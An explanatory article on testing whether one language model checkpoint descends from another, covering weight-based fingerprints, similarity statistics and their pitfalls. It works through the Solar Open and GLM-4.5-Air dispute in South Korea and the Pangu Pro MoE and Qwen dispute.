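# Testing which base model a checkpoint descends from: weight fingerprints, lineage tests and behavioural fingerprints

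## What it means for one model to descend from another

A lineage test is a procedure for deciding, from the models themselves rather than their documentation, whether someone built one trained AI model from another. These are mostly large language models, which compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved file of all those weights at one point in training. Ritch (2026) observes in *Spanner* that developers make most open language models from earlier ones and often document the process badly.

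Suppose a developer hands over a checkpoint and says it is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, a public model from Alibaba. The developer is claiming to have loaded Qwen2.5-7B's weights and trained them further on new data. Qwen2.5-7B is then the declared base. The claim raises three questions. Are the two checkpoints related? If so, which came first? And is Qwen2.5-7B the parent, meaning the immediate predecessor, or a more distant relative?

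Showing that two models are related does not establish which came first or whether one descends from the other. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that most scores for comparing models stay the same when the two models are swapped, so they can reveal a relationship but not its direction. The independence test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) does not distinguish a parent and its child from two children of one ancestor.

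Records of a model's descent are sometimes wrong. One published benchmark lists Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model card, the description that accompanies the weights, names DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the base. Ritch measured the distance between the Nvidia model and Qwen2.5-7B at 1.567, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to about 1.571 (nothing in common), and believes the benchmark is mistaken. Such errors can also affect research on lineage. Li and colleagues took the family trees for their experiments from model cards and repository descriptions, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with what developers declared.

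Licensors want to know which base a model descends from because their licences carry conditions. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, recount how the Llama3-V team released a model derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 in 2024 without crediting it, then admitted the violation and withdrew the model. Someone who buys a model may also take on its ancestor's licence terms, and perhaps its faults. A declared training recipe names a base model, then the amount of further training and the data used. If the named base is false, an inspector can't rely on the rest of the recipe.

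### Descent, independence and distillation

One model descends from another if someone made it by changing the other's weights, in one or more steps. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Meta's Llama 2 through Code Llama, so Code Llama is its parent and Llama 2 is its grandparent. Models made separately from the same parent are siblings.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, passes on behaviour but no weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by taking the weights of a small Qwen model and training them on text from its much larger R1, so the model descends from Qwen even though it was distilled from R1. Tests on outputs alone easily confuse the two relationships. In Ritch's test, PhyloLM, a method that compares generated text, placed unrelated models from the same lab closer together than models from different labs. A distance computed from weights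 showed both kinds of pair as independent.

Zhu and colleagues define independence statistically. Training from scratch begins with a random initialisation θ⁰, a set of random weights. If A is everything that happens afterwards, including the data, its order and every design decision, the finished model is θ = A(θ⁰). Fine-tuning applies another such procedure to a finished model, so θ₂ = A(θ₁), where A is now the fine-tuning procedure. Two models are independent when each descends from its own, separately drawn θ⁰.

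Only the starting point counts as random here. A is a fixed procedure, and applying it to two independent random inputs gives two independent outputs. Two models trained on exactly the same data therefore still count as independent if their starting points were. Zhu and colleagues extend this convention to distillation, so a student model counts as independent of its teacher. This strains the everyday meaning of "independent", since the student plainly learns from the teacher, but the student does not inherit the teacher's particular arrangement of weights.

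They also tested the hardest version of the case by training two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, varying only the initialisation and the order of the data. At four points between 100 million and 18 billion training tokens, the tests with guaranteed error rates showed no convincing evidence of a link. But 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of the roughly 2 trillion used to train Llama 2, so any resemblance that the shared data might produce had little time to develop.

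By the letter of the definition, two models that share only a random initialisation are not independent. Pythia, a family of research models with public training checkpoints, includes two 410-million-parameter runs on nearly the same text. Ritch measured a distance of 0 between them at step 0, so they evidently share an initialisation. The distance then rose to 0.38 by step 512, 1.46 by step 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, close to the maximum. After training, this distance therefore shows little trace of a shared random initialisation, so in practice descent means descent from a checkpoint that had already learned a good deal.

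### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. A token's vector is the start of the residual stream, the running state that passes through the whole model. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. After the last block, a second table, or in some models the embedding table itself, is used to convert the stream into scores for each possible next token.

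A block has two halves. The attention half uses four matrices to bring in information from earlier tokens. The query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, the value matrix determines what to take from it, and the output matrix puts the result back into the stream. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices.

The other half is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each token separately. In its common gated form it computes, for an input x,

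D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)),

where G is the gate projection, U the up projection and D the down projection, σ is a simple non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One row of G, the same row of U and the matching column of D together make up a hidden unit. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units in each block. Before each half, most current models normalise the stream and multiply every channel by a learned number, the normalisation weight.

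### One model, many files

A model's file can change completely while its behaviour stays the same. Take a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds the three products to give the output. Let the incoming weights be 2, −1 and 3, and the outgoing weights 1, 4 and −2. For x = 1 the units give 2, 0 and 3, and the output is 2 + 0 − 6 = −4.

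If the third unit is stored first instead, the incoming weights become 3, 2 and −1, and the outgoing weights become −2, 1 and 4. All six positions in the file now hold a different number. The output is still −4, and it matches the original for every other x too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the model's outputs unchanged. One example is applying the same reordering to the rows of G and U and the columns of D in a gated MLP. Another is doubling a normalisation weight and halving the numbers it multiplies in the next matrices. The entire residual stream can also be rotated, provided that the matrices on either side are adjusted to compensate.

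Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts each weight in place, so a descendant normally keeps its parent's numbering of units, and the two files can be compared position by position. Independently trained models share no such numbering. A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units without reducing its quality. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling after fine-tuning defeats the simpler of their tests.

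### How developers make descendants, and how far the weights move

The natural way to measure how far a descendant has moved from its parent is to divide the norm of the update, the difference between their weights, by the norm of the parent's weights. (The norm is the square root of the sum of squares.) Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, computed this ratio for several public 7- and 8-billion-parameter models whose developers had released the intermediate checkpoints.

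| Training step | Size of update | Stored weights left exactly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Late stretch of pretraining | 37–38% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) | 15–16% | 1% |
| Preference tuning (training on better and worse answers) | 0.04–0.14% | 26–79% |
| Reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that pass a check) | 0.06–0.15% | 53–79% |

The last column partly reflects how the weights are stored. The released files use a 16-bit number format so coarse that rounding erases many small changes. The resulting exact matches are useful evidence of descent, since independent training would be very unlikely to reproduce more than half of a parent's weights bit for bit.

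The fine-tuning row comes from two large runs on one model, Olmo-3-7B, and smaller jobs change the weights much less. When Shiromani fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps at three learning rates, each ten times the last, the weights moved by up to 0.13%, 0.6% and 3.7%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also supports the ordering of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as it found substantially smaller changes from reinforcement learning in both Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

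Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on large amounts of raw text. Llemma was trained on 750 billion more tokens after Llama 2, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself, and Zhu and colleagues still easily detected the link between the two models.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and involves no training. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding shifts a typical weight matrix by 9–12% of its norm, around a hundred times as far as reinforcement learning moves a model. On Ritch's scale, 4-bit rounding produced a distance of 0.258, compared with about 0.29 between the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B. A large difference between two weight files is therefore poor evidence that much training separates them.

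Other methods change the model's shape or mix several sources:

- Pruning removes layers or hidden units. Meta cut Llama-3.1-8B from 32 blocks to 28, and from 14,336 hidden units per block to 8,192, to initialise Llama-3.2-3B. The still smaller Llama-3.2-1B went through pruning and then long distillation, after which Ritch's distance to the 8B model was 1.565, as if the two were strangers. Zhu and colleagues, matching hidden units block by block, could still tell which blocks of the large model had gone into the small one.
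- Upcycling copies a model's MLP layers to form a mixture of experts, a design with many parallel MLPs of which each token uses only a few. Ritch assembled such models from four copies or fine-tunes of Qwen3-0.6B and measured distances of only 0.006 to 0.047.
- Merging averages or splices the weights of several models, so a merge has more than one parent. An even average of the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B lay about 0.14 from each. DARE, a recipe that randomly discards part of each update and scales up the rest, left its merge 0.77 to 0.81 from each parent.

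### Levels of access, and how to read the results

The developer's choice of what to expose limits what a tester can compute. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the tester has the weights. With grey-box access, which many commercial services provide, the tester can send prompts and see the probabilities of individual tokens. With black-box access, the tester sees only the generated text. An inspector who has both the submitted checkpoint and the public base can compute the most.

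Some owners plant a secret mark in a model before release so that they can recognise it later. Xu and colleagues call this invasive fingerprinting, and distinguish it from intrinsic fingerprinting, which uses features that ordinary training produces. Planted marks can't help identify a public base that was released without one, so checking a declared base generally depends on intrinsic evidence.

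In a lineage test, the p-value is the probability that two independent models would look at least as closely related as the pair under test. Zhu and colleagues compared up projections and got a p-value of 0.36 for Llama-2-7B and the independently trained Amber. For Llama-2-7B and its fine-tune Vicuna-7B v1.5, the p-value was too small to store as a standard 64-bit number.

The false positive rate is the share of unrelated model pairs that a test wrongly flags as related. Li and colleagues ran an existing output-based test on 2,400 unrelated pairs and got one false positive, a rate of 0.04%. The test also missed 14 of 160 true descendants.

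AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms, is the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen related pair as more closely related than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Methods with similar AUCs can still detect very different shares of related pairs when false positives are kept low, which matters if the result will be used to accuse someone. In Ritch's comparison, two older weight-based methods, HuRef and Trace, both had an AUC of about 0.96, but with false positives held to 1%, HuRef detected 87% of related pairs and Trace 67%.

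## Comparing parameters directly, and the Solar Open dispute

The simplest lineage test directly compares the corresponding weights of two models, but its results are easy to misread. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean startup Sionic AI, used it to accuse another startup, Upstage, of submitting a modified Chinese model to a national competition. His main evidence was a similarity score of 96.8%, but unrelated models can easily score that high on the weights he compared. He apologised within two days.

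### Configuration, tokenizer and code

An open model normally comes with a configuration file that gives the number of blocks, the width of the residual stream and similar settings. These settings determine the shape of every tensor, the array that holds one set of weights. Ko claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In the table below, the Solar Open figures and the detail about GLM's dense opening blocks come from the Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). The other GLM figures come from Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, UNU's *GLM-4.5* and the Korean news site Digital Today.

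| Setting | Solar Open 100B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Blocks | 48 | 46 |
| Attention heads per block | 64 | 96 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 196,608 | about 150,000 |
| Opening blocks with one dense MLP instead of experts | none | yes |

Upstage could not have made Solar Open just by loading GLM-4.5-Air and training it further, because some of the two models' tensors have different shapes. For example, Solar Open's 64 heads of 128 numbers each need a query matrix with 8,192 rows, while GLM-4.5-Air's 96 heads of the same size need 12,288. This mismatch doesn't rule out other kinds of descent, because developers can change a model's shape and keep much of what it learned. Pruning can remove heads, and depth up-scaling copies existing blocks to make a deeper model. Upstage expects to use depth up-scaling to enlarge Solar Open itself to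 about 200 billion parameters.

A match in shape is weak evidence of descent, because developers publish their architectures and copy what works. Upstage writes that it kept its expert settings close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 8 of 128 experts active for each token plus one that is always active. Two models can have identical settings but share no weights, like the two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different initialisations.

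The models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, can be compared as a similar clue. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that Solar Open shared only about 80,000 tokens with GLM, or 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. The same tokens make up about 53% of GLM's vocabulary, so the percentage depends on which vocabulary is used as the denominator. A low overlap also does not rule out descent, because a developer can replace the tokenizer and keep most of the model.

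Solar Open's code did derive from code for GLM-4, a Chinese model. A user on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, pointed out that Solar Open's model file credited the dense version of GLM-4 but looked more like the mixture-of-experts version, down to a distinctive variable name. A maintainer at Upstage agreed. Hugging Face now builds several of Solar Open's components directly on the GLM-4 mixture-of-experts code in Transformers, a standard package for running open models. But this code only specifies what to compute with the weights, so it can run weights from any source if they have the right shapes.

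### Cosine similarity and distance

Once the tester has paired up tensors of equal shape, each pair can be treated as two long vectors, a and b. Their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the norm of a. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

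The relative size of an update, which Shiromani measured for several public models, gives nearly the same information as the cosine similarity between parent and descendant. If their weights have equal norms and the difference between them has d times that norm, their cosine is 1 − d²/2. The 15–16% change from large-scale supervised fine-tuning therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.988, and the 37–38% change over a late stretch of pretraining to about 0.93.

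Whether 0.93 is a high score depends on what unrelated models score on the same tensor. The entries of a large weight matrix start as random numbers around zero, so when two models are independent, the positive and negative products in the cosine mostly cancel. For n independent entries, the cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. This is about 0.00024 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries. Training introduces some structure, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a cosine of 0.93 between two such matrices would still be overwhelming evidence of a link. For normalisation weights, however, even unrelated models can score 0.99.

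### The shared-mean effect

Normalisation weights usually start at exactly 1, and in many models they stay mostly positive. Any two sets therefore point in roughly the same direction.

Suppose that a and b are independent vectors of n numbers, each with mean m and standard deviation s. The product of two matching entries averages m², so a · b is about nm². The square of an entry averages m² + s², so the product of the two norms is about n(m² + s²). Dividing one by the other gives

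cos(a, b) ≈ m² / (m² + s²).

The expected cosine is 0.99 if the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, and about 0.97 if it is 0.18 of the mean. Two unrelated models can therefore produce either of the figures that circulated in the Solar Open dispute.

The vectors a = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and b = (1.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1.1) show the effect. Their dot product is 4.00 and each squared norm is 4.04, so their cosine is 0.99. Subtracting the mean, 1, from every entry leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The entrywise products are now −0.01, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to zero, so the cosine is zero.

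Subtracting each vector's own mean before taking the cosine gives the Pearson correlation, r, which measures whether the same entries are above average in both vectors. The raw cosine can mislead even when the two means differ, because only each vector's spread relative to its mean matters. Solar Open's normalisation weights average 0.3 to 0.4 and GLM's about 1.0, and the raw cosine doesn't reflect that difference either.

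### The accusation and the verification meeting

The South Korean government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 and selected five teams that August. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament in which the state supplies computing power and data and eliminates teams at each round. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry judged originality by evidence such as random initialisation and a fully traceable training history, and that a model that reused trained weights would not qualify. Upstage presented Solar Open on 30 December, and the first elimination was due in January.

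Ko published his claim two days later, on LinkedIn and GitHub. Press reports put the cosine similarity of the two models' LayerNorm (normalisation) weights at 96.8%. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* adds that the figure applied to "certain sections". The other figure, 0.99, comes from Sionic AI's later account of its first report. When the company recalculated the scores for one of the two normalisation vectors in each block, the highest score at any layer was 0.99 and the average over matching layers was 0.95. Both published figures therefore probably describe selected layers.

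Upstage held a public verification meeting in Seoul on 2 January. Kim argued that high cosine similarities between normalisation weights are typical of language models, and compared Ko's method to finding that two English dictionaries have similar contents. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Upstage had also calculated Pearson correlations, which showed no matching pattern.

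Another of Kim's arguments was weaker. He said the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of Solar Open and the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The first number is right, because two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 48 blocks come to 393,216 weights, out of 102.6 billion. But it is only the share of the model that Ko's score covered, so it doesn't show whether the rest differs from other models. KoreaTechDesk misreported it as a finding that only 0.0004% of the weights matched.

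Kim also showed training logs, intermediate checkpoints and loss curves. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A randomly initialised model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly equal probability, so with 196,608 tokens its loss should start near ln(196,608), about 12.2. An ordinary fine-tune starts far lower. Kim's curves started high and fell gradually, as expected for a model trained from scratch. But giving a trained model a new, random embedding table would also raise its initial loss, so the intermediate checkpoints are more useful evidence if outsiders can examine them.

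Ko deleted the first report and changed his argument. He wrote that the two models' token embeddings had almost the same distribution because their architecture and training code were nearly identical, and that Upstage should have credited the code. Kim replied that developers such as Zhipu do not release their training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. The code Upstage had demonstrably borrowed was for running the model.

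Ko then apologised on 2 January, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, or on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily. He accepted that cosine similarity between layer values could not establish that two models shared weights.

### Sionic AI's second analysis

The revised report adds the comparisons that the first one needed. INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, shows how similar a real descendant is to its base model. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE is an independent model with the same width of 4,096, so it shows how much similarity arises by chance.

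| Pair | Relationship | Raw cosine | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | parent and fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Solar Open's raw cosine similarity to GLM is no higher than its similarity to Phi. After subtracting the mean, its correlation (r) with GLM is about the same as for the independent pairs. For unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers, r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so values of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily arise by chance.

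Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had inserted or removed blocks. Each layer of a descendant should resemble its counterpart in the base model far more than the other layers. The average correlation was 0.013 for matching layers and 0.011 for mismatched ones, and no shifted alignment had a notably higher correlation.

Some details in the report are unreliable. It gives the matching layers an average cosine of 0.9497 with a standard deviation of 0.0012, which is arithmetically impossible if one of the 47 layers scored 0.99. The main result does not depend on that precision, since the known descendant scored 1.00 and the disputed pair scored 0.01.

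The company also checked whether the developers of INTELLECT-3 had frozen the normalisation weights during fine-tuning. They had not, since fine-tuning changed up to 96% of the values in the early layers, though only about 0.1% in the deep ones. Sionic AI suggests that a match between frozen weights would not have been evidence of descent. This seems wrong, because the frozen values would still have come from GLM's training, and a model trained separately would be very unlikely to have the same ones.

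These results are strong evidence against Solar Open being an ordinary fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air. They can't rule out a disguised one, because a developer can rescale each normalisation weight separately without affecting the model's outputs. Sionic AI therefore withdrew its inference, but it lists the models' relationship as "unclear" on this evidence and recommends fingerprinting methods that use more of the model, such as HuRef.

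### The government's decision

The science ministry announced the first-round results on 15 January, and Upstage advanced. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) transcribes a briefing in which Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said officials had checked the technical reports of all the teams except Naver Cloud and confirmed that those teams designed and trained their own models. Expert reviewers criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had cited their references, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a reason to fail them.

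Naver Cloud was disqualified for reusing weights. Its model processed video and audio with encoders, separate networks that convert them into a form the language model can use. Naver had taken these encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family and left their weights unchanged. The ministry didn't need a lineage test to discover this, because Naver had disclosed it in its technical report. Kan and colleagues write that the government had been unclear about the rules, and that only after the teams had submitted their models it decided that teams could use foreign architectures but had to train every component themselves.

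Ryu did not mention any comparison of weights when clearing Upstage, so the decision is evidence about Upstage's documentation more than an independent finding about Solar Open's ancestry. Upstage survived the next cut on 18 August (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). According to Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), two finalists will be chosen in February 2027.

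### Choosing better tensors

Normalisation weights are weak evidence of descent because a model has few of them and independent models start them at the same values. Direct comparison works well on the large attention and MLP matrices, which have millions of entries and start from different random values in each model, provided that nobody has reordered or rescaled the weights.

Another advantage of the embedding table is that each row belongs to a known token, so a tester can compare the rows of shared tokens even when the two models use different tokenizers. For Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, that would mean about 80,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 328 million pairs of values. The tester should again subtract the means first. If the tables don't match, the tester still needs to check the attention and MLP matrices, because a developer who changes the tokenizer may rebuild the embeddings.

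Ko's second claim, about the distribution of the embeddings, relied on a much weaker comparison, because two embedding tables can contain the same spread of values while giving every token an unrelated vector. Such summary statistics can still provide some information about lineage, and the earlier dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE centred on them.

Ko could have found his mistake with simple checks before posting. Running the same calculation on GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE would have given 0.99 for two models that nobody thinks are related. Shuffling the entries of one vector would have exposed the problem without a third model. Shuffling destroys any inherited pattern but keeps the mean and spread, so the cosine would have stayed high. Tests that give a p-value develop this idea into a formal procedure. He could also have subtracted the means, reported every layer, or tried a single large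 matrix of matching shape. In his apology, Ko said he had judged it right to alert the public quickly, before further internal and cross-verification, because the model was a matter of national discussion.

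## Fingerprints from layer statistics, and the Pangu Pro MoE dispute

Some weight fingerprints reduce each layer of a model to a few numbers. This lets a tester compare models whose tensors have different shapes, but unrelated models can easily have similar numbers. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI used such a fingerprint to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

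### The standard-deviation profile

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, take the query, key, value and output matrices from each attention layer and compute the standard deviation of each matrix's entries. A model with L layers then has four profiles, one for each type of matrix, of the form

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L).

They normalize each profile to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then compute the Pearson correlation between the two models' profiles for each type of matrix. The overall score is the average of the four correlations. Normalizing makes the profiles easier to plot together but doesn't affect the score, because a Pearson correlation doesn't depend on a profile's mean or scale.

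Each matrix gives one number whatever its size, so the method can compare models of different widths. If the models have different depths, Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter profile by linear interpolation. They prefer attention matrices because normalisation weights are easy to manipulate and upcycling can alter the MLPs.

Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its standard deviation. Multiplying every layer's matrix by the same factor doesn't change the correlation either, but using a different factor in each layer does. In many models, a developer could double one layer's query matrix and halve its key matrix without changing the outputs. The developer could give the model almost any query profile by choosing a different factor for each layer.

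### The claim about Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. HonestAGI posted its paper on GitHub on 4 July, arguing that Huawei had upcycled the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B and then trained the result further.

The profiles of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. When Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family between 0.4 and 0.9. They also reported very similar MLP statistics for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

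To check the method, they examined models with known parents. The profiles of Llama-3.1-70B and Nvidia's fine-tune of it were almost identical. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a 1.8-billion-parameter model, also kept a profile similar to its parent's.

Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei randomly initialised the embeddings of tokens that didn't match, but they don't test this. According to Huawei's technical report, Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign of how well the fingerprint survives further training, but that assumes Pangu descends from Qwen, which is what they set out to prove.

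zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reports that the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code naming "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". As in the Solar Open case, this is evidence of borrowed code but not of borrowed weights.

### Huawei's reply and the later evidence

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had developed and trained the model independently on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai reports that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other developers' open-source code.

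HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but the paper is still online. The Decoder, a technology news site, also found a copy of the analysis in the Wayback Machine. According to *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a later lineage tool, no neutral party could rerun the numbers. This seems overstated, because Huawei had released the weights and the fingerprint requires only the standard deviation of each attention matrix.

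At least one other group has tested Pangu. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) uses a different weight-based method to compare 25 models, and lists Pangu under "models of unclear origin" among the relationships it identified. This suggests that Pangu matched another model, but the entry doesn't name an ancestor, so it doesn't confirm the Qwen claim. When the head of the Pangu models left Huawei in 2026, Digitimes reported that the departure had revived scrutiny of the dispute.

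There is therefore good evidence that Huawei's code drew on Qwen's, but it is unresolved whether Pangu's weights began as Qwen's. The accusation that the weights did depends mostly on how often unrelated models score as high as 0.927.

### How unrelated models can have similar profiles

Yoon and colleagues' tests on known descendants show that the profile can survive training, but not that unrelated models rarely match. Pearson correlation removes the shared mean that caused the error in the Solar Open case, but it doesn't remove a shared trend. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise steadily. The standard deviations of unrelated models may also share a trend, since layers at similar depths often have similar functions and many developers use similar initialisation and training settings.

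In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) recomputed the fingerprint on 27 pairs of models from different developers. The pairs scored 0.74 on average, and five scored above Pangu's 0.927. The table shows some of their results alongside Yoon and colleagues' score for the disputed pair.

| Pair | Relationship | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version | parent and fine-tune | 1.000 |
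| LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B | same developer, different sizes | 0.984 |
| LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | different developers | 0.956 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | different developers | 0.952 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | disputed | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B | different developers | 0.492 |

The 27 pairs come from only eight models. Six have a broadly similar design, modelled on Llama, while Gemma and Falcon differ more. The 14 pairs among those six average 0.89 and include all five scores above 0.927. The 13 pairs that include Gemma or Falcon average 0.58. This suggests that similar architecture and training can produce similar profiles without shared weights.

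The exact figures are somewhat doubtful. Chen and colleagues also propose their own score, which uses a statistic almost equivalent to the standard deviation but covers three MLP matrices as well as the four attention matrices. For Mistral and DeepSeek, the older fingerprint gives 0.93 and the new score gives 0.17. Both can be right only if the MLP correlations average about −0.84, which seems unlikely. Chen and colleagues may have computed the older fingerprint differently from Yoon and colleagues.

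A separate evaluation also found that related and unrelated pairs overlap. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, tested the fingerprint on 150 pairs, 60 of them related. Its AUC was 0.957. With false positives held to 1%, it detected 75% of the related pairs overall, but the rate depended heavily on how the developers had made the descendant:

| Change to the parent | Related pairs detected |
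|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Adding image, video or audio input | 100% |
| Upcycling | 80% |
| Pruning | 40% |
| Continued pretraining | 30% |

Each row covers ten pairs. One false alarm among the 90 unrelated pairs would be a rate of 1.1%, so the 1% limit allows none. Seven of the ten models with continued pretraining therefore scored no higher than the most similar unrelated pair. Even the fine-tuned models averaged only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for unrelated pairs, although their profiles should have matched almost perfectly.

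Pangu was allegedly upcycled and then given a very large amount of further training. A score of 0.927 is plausible for a model with that history, but also for an independent model of similar design. The score was a good reason to investigate further, but not enough to support an accusation of plagiarism.

### Singular values

A matrix's singular-value spectrum describes it in more detail than the standard deviation of its entries. Multiplying vectors by a matrix rotates them, stretches them along perpendicular axes, and rotates them again (either rotation may include a reflection). The singular values are the stretch factors, usually listed from largest to smallest.

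For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that extends 3 units from its centre in one direction and 1 unit in the other. The matrix's singular values are therefore 3 and 1. Rotating the ellipse by 45 degrees gives a combined matrix with rows (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71). All four entries have changed, but the ellipse has the same dimensions, so the singular values are still 3 and 1.

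The general proof takes one line. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA. A rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix, so

(RA)ᵀ(RA) = AᵀRᵀRA = AᵀA.

Rotating on the other side or reordering rows or columns doesn't change the singular values either, but rescaling rows or columns unequally does. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) rescaled the hidden units of small descendant networks, with compensating changes that kept the outputs the same. The AUC of a test based on singular values fell from 1 to 0, meaning every unrelated pair now looked closer than every related one.

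A spectrum records how strongly a matrix stretches vectors, but not in which directions. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has millions of entries but only 4,096 singular values, so many very different matrices share the same spectrum. At initialisation, large random matrices with the same shape and standard deviation have nearly the same spectrum, so any differences between independent models of the same design must come mostly from training. This may be why Thakur and Khoury's singular-value test had an AUC of only 0.73 on small, briefly trained GPT-2 models, even though nobody had tried to disguise them.

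The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. If the entries average about zero, their standard deviation is therefore close to

√(Σσᵢ² / N),

where N is the number of entries and σᵢ here is the i-th singular value. The standard-deviation profile is thus already a summary of the spectrum, reduced to one number per matrix.

### Tests based on spectra

For their own score, Chen and colleagues compute √(Σσᵢ²), which they call spectral energy, for each attention and MLP matrix. They correlate the two models' values across layers and average the correlations over the seven types of matrix. Their 20 pairs with a shared base all scored at least 0.997, while ten pairs of different-sized models from the same series scored at most 0.930.

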